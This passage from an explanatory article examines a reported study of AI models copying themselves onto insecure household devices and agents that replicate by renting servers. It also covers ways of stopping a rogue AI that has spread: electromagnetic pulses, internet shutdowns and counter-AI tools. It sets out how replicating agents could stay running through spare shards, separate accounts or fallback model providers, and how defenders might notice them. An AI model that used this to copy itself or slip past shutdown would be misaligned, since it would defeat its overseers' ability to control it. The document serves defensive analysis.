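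Anthropic has commercial reasons to draw attention to dangers from models that anyone can download, since it sells access to models it keeps private. It also filed to go public soon after the study appeared. But most of the evidence against alarm comes from the study itself, including the slow boxes, the missing passwords and the failure of every small model, so Martin's complaint applies better to the headline than to the experiments.

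### Is it really a worm?

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a well-known analysis of Mirai, told Engadget that Anthropic's talk of self-replication was "somewhat of a misnomer". An ordinary worm puts an exact, working copy of itself on each new machine, whereas a television box that holds two layers of a model has only part of that model.

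Bailey is right about the individual boxes. But if a group of 15 boxes took over 15 more and installed all thirty layers across them, there would be two complete models, and each could make another. It seems reasonable to call this replication if we count groups instead of boxes, though nobody has shown a group doing it.

He expects a real AI botnet to look more like a *dropper*, a small program that gets into a device and then installs other code. Most devices would hold only a small tool that took instructions from elsewhere in the network, and the model would run on a few better machines. This would be far more practical than putting part of a model in every oven, but it would also make the botnet easier to stop, because defenders could target the machines running the model first and deal with the ovens later.

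Bailey also doubts that adaptability is as new as Anthropic suggests. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but a person had to prepare a version for each kind of processor. A model could take over that work, which would make botnets cheaper to build but wouldn't enable them to do anything new. He doesn't think Anthropic has convincingly demonstrated even this.

### Why shards are easier to stop than replicas

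Suppose each television box is working 95% of the time and the boxes fail independently. A model divided among 15 boxes works only when all of them do, so the share of the time it works is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

The system is down more than half the time, even though each device is quite reliable. For the system to work 95% of the time, every device would have to work about 99.7% of the time, which is hard to achieve with cheap devices that people unplug when they need the outlet.

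If each box instead held a full copy of a smaller model, a working copy would remain unless all 15 boxes failed at once. The chance of that at any given moment is 0.05¹⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁰. On average, about 14 of the 15 copies would be working.

The builder of such a system could also keep spares. If two boxes held each shard, the model would work whenever at least one box of every pair did:

| Arrangement | Boxes | Share of the time that a complete model works |
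|---|---|---|
| One model divided among 15 boxes | 15 | 46% |
| Two separate groups of 15, at least one complete | 30 | 71% |
| Two boxes for each shard, either of which will do | 30 | 96% |
| A full copy on each box | 15 | Almost 100% |

Thirty boxes are much more reliable when they can stand in for each other than when they form two separate groups. But software would have to detect each failure and redirect the numbers to a spare over connections between homes, without a person in charge.

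These figures hold only if the boxes fail independently, but real failures often have a common cause. A power cut can switch off a whole street, and a security update can close the same weakness on every box of one make. If there is a 1% chance that something disables every box at once, the chance that all 15 full copies fail together is at least 1%. Defenders therefore do better to look for a weakness that all the copies share than to pursue the copies one at a time.

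Suppose a cleanup reaches one device in ten, chosen at random. If every device held a full copy of the model, 90% of the copies would keep running. If each copy were split across a group of 15 devices with no spares, only 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of the groups would still be complete. The leftover devices could form new groups, but a broken group can't plan its own repair because it no longer has a working model. A simpler program or another working group would have to do that.

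A would-be builder's problem is fitting a full copy of the model on one device. The more capable the model, the more devices it has to be split across, and the more easily the loss of one device stops it. This constraint will weaken as small models improve, since they would need fewer shards. They could also do more of the copying.

### How fast, and how noticeable?

Anthropic calculated what a model could do with as many devices as Kimwolf had at its peak, which it puts at over two million. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Running this way, the devices would have roughly the computing capacity of 40 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny amount for an AI company, so matching one H100 would take about 50,000 television boxes.

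Tom's Hardware adds that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of an agent's work. That total is correct, but the spread would take less time because every new group could help infect the remaining devices. Growing from one group to 131,000 groups would take about 17 doublings, or about 50 days if a group running Gemma could copy itself in 71 hours, the lower end of Anthropic's estimate.

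That assumes the group works out the method once and then repeats it quickly on the other boxes. If it needed 71 hours for each of the 15 boxes, it would take about 44 days to copy itself, and 17 doublings would take more than two years. The time should be closer to the faster case for boxes of the same make, and closer to the slower one for a mixture of unfamiliar devices. Both calculations also assume that no group breaks down and nobody cleans a box, and neither seems likely given the previous calculations. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, but a group of 15 that needs 44 days to copy itself would probably lose a member first.

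Defenders would also have time to notice. O'Reilly said of larger models that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. Gemma is smaller, but at half a byte per weight a full set of shards still comes to 13 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware says the constant communication between shards would also expose the system, but this is less certain because the traffic could be light. If each box passes on 4,000 two-byte numbers per token, it sends about 3 kilobytes a second, much less than streaming a film requires. An internet provider might notice that a television box was exchanging data with the same unfamiliar machines all night for no obvious reason, but only if someone was looking for that pattern.

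Zhou and Freeman present this as only one way a model might spread. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes their description of a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, but they also mention a model that breaks into data centres or one that tricks people into paying for its computing. For household devices, they recommend familiar measures, such as stronger passwords and the kind of quarantine that worked against Mirai.

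### An agent made of text files

An agent can also spread without carrying a model. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, turns a language model into an agent that can work on a computer for long periods. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, describe an agent's character, goals and history and distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. For each decision, the program usually sends text to a company's model and acts on the reply.

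Such an agent could copy itself by renting a server, installing OpenClaw there and uploading its files. Some AI safety writers call such an agent a personality self-replicator. On a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, its files would take about 0.04 seconds to send. A program that carries its own model would also have to send the model's weights, and 13 gigabytes of weights would take nearly three hours. That program would also need much more skill to copy itself.

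But it depends on a model that somebody else runs. If a thousand copies all call one company's model through the same account, the company can stop them all by closing the account, without knowing where any of them is. The copies' files would still be on a thousand servers, but they would do nothing until something read them. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents in much the same way, by cancelling the passwords they were using.

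The agent's builder can make this harder by giving each copy its own account or a list of other companies to try. An agent might also switch to an openly available model on a rented server. The server company or the payment processor could then shut it down, but they would first have to recognise the agent among their ordinary customers. If the agent ran an open model on hijacked machines instead, it would no longer need any of these companies, but it would face the same problems of size and speed as Gemma on the television boxes.

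If an agent's model were replaced, the new model would read the same files but might follow them more cautiously or more recklessly than the old one did. Someone who counts agents by their files would say that the agent had survived the change, while Beckmann and Butlin, who thought that a conversation gets a new mind when its model changes, would probably say that it hadn't. A provider who wants to stop a scam only needs to know whether the scam continues.

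In 2026 the security firm Symantec observed an AI agent through a decoy. If such an agent calls a company's model from the decoy, defenders may be able to use the address it contacts to work out whom to ask for help. But a decoy can't show how many other copies exist, or whether any of them avoided it.

### Fighting it everywhere at once

In a paper that the American research institute RAND published in November 2025, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer considered what governments could do if an AI had spread around the world and nobody could shut it down by ordinary means. He examined three drastic responses: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. He warned that the existing options might not work.

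An electromagnetic pulse sounds like the most decisive response. A nuclear weapon that explodes hundreds of kilometres up sends gamma rays into the atmosphere, where they knock electrons out of atoms. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, making them give off a very short, powerful burst of radio energy. The burst can damage electronics by causing sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. A slower effect of the explosion sends currents through long power lines and can damage the grid's transformers.

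The short pulse reaches everything in a straight line from the explosion as far as the horizon. If the Earth's radius is R and the explosion is at height h, the edge of the affected area is at a distance Rθ along the ground, where

cos θ = R/(R + h).

The pulse from an explosion at a height of 400 km would reach a circle about 2,200 km in radius, or about 3% of the Earth's surface. Covering the whole planet would take more than 34 explosions, because the circles would have to overlap to leave no gaps. The pulse would also vary in strength within each circle.

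Nobody knows how much equipment it would destroy. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon at this height over the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. About 300 streetlights went out in Hawaii, some 1,450 km away, but most of the lights stayed on. Modern electronics may be more sensitive, but a small device with short wires picks up less energy than a power line does, and a shielded data centre or an unplugged disk may escape damage. Even scattered damage would badly disrupt a model divided into groups of 15, but the model could be restarted from one surviving copy of the weights.

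The people below would lose much more than the AI would. Hospitals, water pumps and food warehouses depend on the same electricity, and the explosions would also damage satellites. Another nuclear power might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. It is hard to imagine this being a sensible choice unless the AI was about to do something even worse and there was good reason to think the pulse would stop it. The second condition would be very hard to meet, because the pulse's effect on the AI is uncertain.

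### Switching off the internet

A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws these announcements, the others no longer have a route for sending it data. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect, and most of Egypt's networks disappeared from the internet within an hour.

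Governments would have to shut down networks in nearly every country at once, because no single switch controls them all. Shutting down the domain name system wouldn't be enough, since a program that has stored numerical addresses can keep using them. Governments would also have to cut satellite connections. If a few countries refused, the AI and anyone who wanted to help it could continue operating there.

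How much a shutdown achieved would depend on how the AI was built:

- A model with shards in different homes would stop at once, because the boxes could no longer exchange numbers. One whose shards were all in the same building could continue.
- A full copy would keep running on its machine. It couldn't spread over the internet or send stolen data anywhere, but it could still damage whatever was on its local network.
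- An agent made of text files would lose contact with the company's model and stop, unless it had a model nearby.

Shutting down the networks would not delete the model, and surviving copies could carry on when the networks reconnected. The shutdown would therefore be worthwhile only if people used the time to clean the infected machines. They would have to do so without the internet, which they normally use to distribute security updates and coordinate their work. Facebook faced a smaller version of this problem in October 2021, when a mistake cut its network off from the rest of the internet for about six hours. Its engineers had trouble getting into the buildings where they could fix the problem, partly because the systems they relied on were offline too.

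During a worldwide network shutdown, card payments would fail and hospitals would lose access to many of their records. After a few days, the shutdown might do more damage than most imaginable botnets. Nearly a million machines still had the Conficker worm after six years, so cleaning the world's television boxes is unlikely to take only a few days. A short shutdown of particular networks looks much more useful, especially if defenders have already found a weakness that they can fix while the AI is isolated.

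### Sending software after software

Specialised AI tools would avoid some of this damage by acting only on infected machines. Such a tool might find and delete the rogue AI, or occupy the processors and memory the AI needs. It could spread between machines, perhaps through the same weaknesses the rogue AI had used. If the AI had since closed those weaknesses, the tool would have to find others.

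People have tried a simpler version without AI. In August 2003, a worm called Welchia began spreading through a Windows weakness that another worm, Blaster, was already using. Welchia deleted Blaster from the machines it entered and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It also scanned for new machines so heavily that it clogged networks, and administrators had to remove it as well. The unexplained update that shut down Mozi's machines in 2023 had fewer side effects, but it relied on channels Mozi already had.

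A tool that could find and defeat an adaptable AI would be more dangerous than Welchia if it went wrong. It might delete a hospital's legitimate software, or keep spreading after its work was finished. The researchers who controlled Torpig for ten days wouldn't even change its settings, for fear of breaking a critical machine. The tool's makers would need a reliable way to stop it, such as making each copy expire after a few days unless it received a signed message, but this mechanism would be an obvious target for the tool's opponents.

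This is still the most promising of the three, because mistakes found in testing can be corrected before anyone uses the tool on the world's computers. A tool that could find and report infected machines but not delete anything would also be useful. But nobody has built such a tool, so governments can't count on one, and one built for today's models may be of little use against whatever eventually escapes.

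### Whom to blame

Before choosing any of these responses, a government would want to know whose AI it was facing. In four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 on responding to an AI crisis, participants' responses depended on who they thought was responsible.

If a foreign state has launched the attack, threats against its leaders might persuade it to stop. If the AI is acting alone, threats are useless, and that same state may be a victim whose help everyone needs. If criminals are behind the attack, the police might find someone who knows how to turn the AI off.

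Investigators may learn very little from the infected machines about who released the program or where it started. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so finding its weights on a server doesn't show who put them there, and a program that has spread through ten countries may have started in any of them or somewhere else. Even Hugging Face, with detailed records of thousands of actions, couldn't tell that its attackers came from OpenAI until OpenAI told it. A government that couldn't wait a week for an answer might threaten a country whose engineers were disconnecting their own infected networks.
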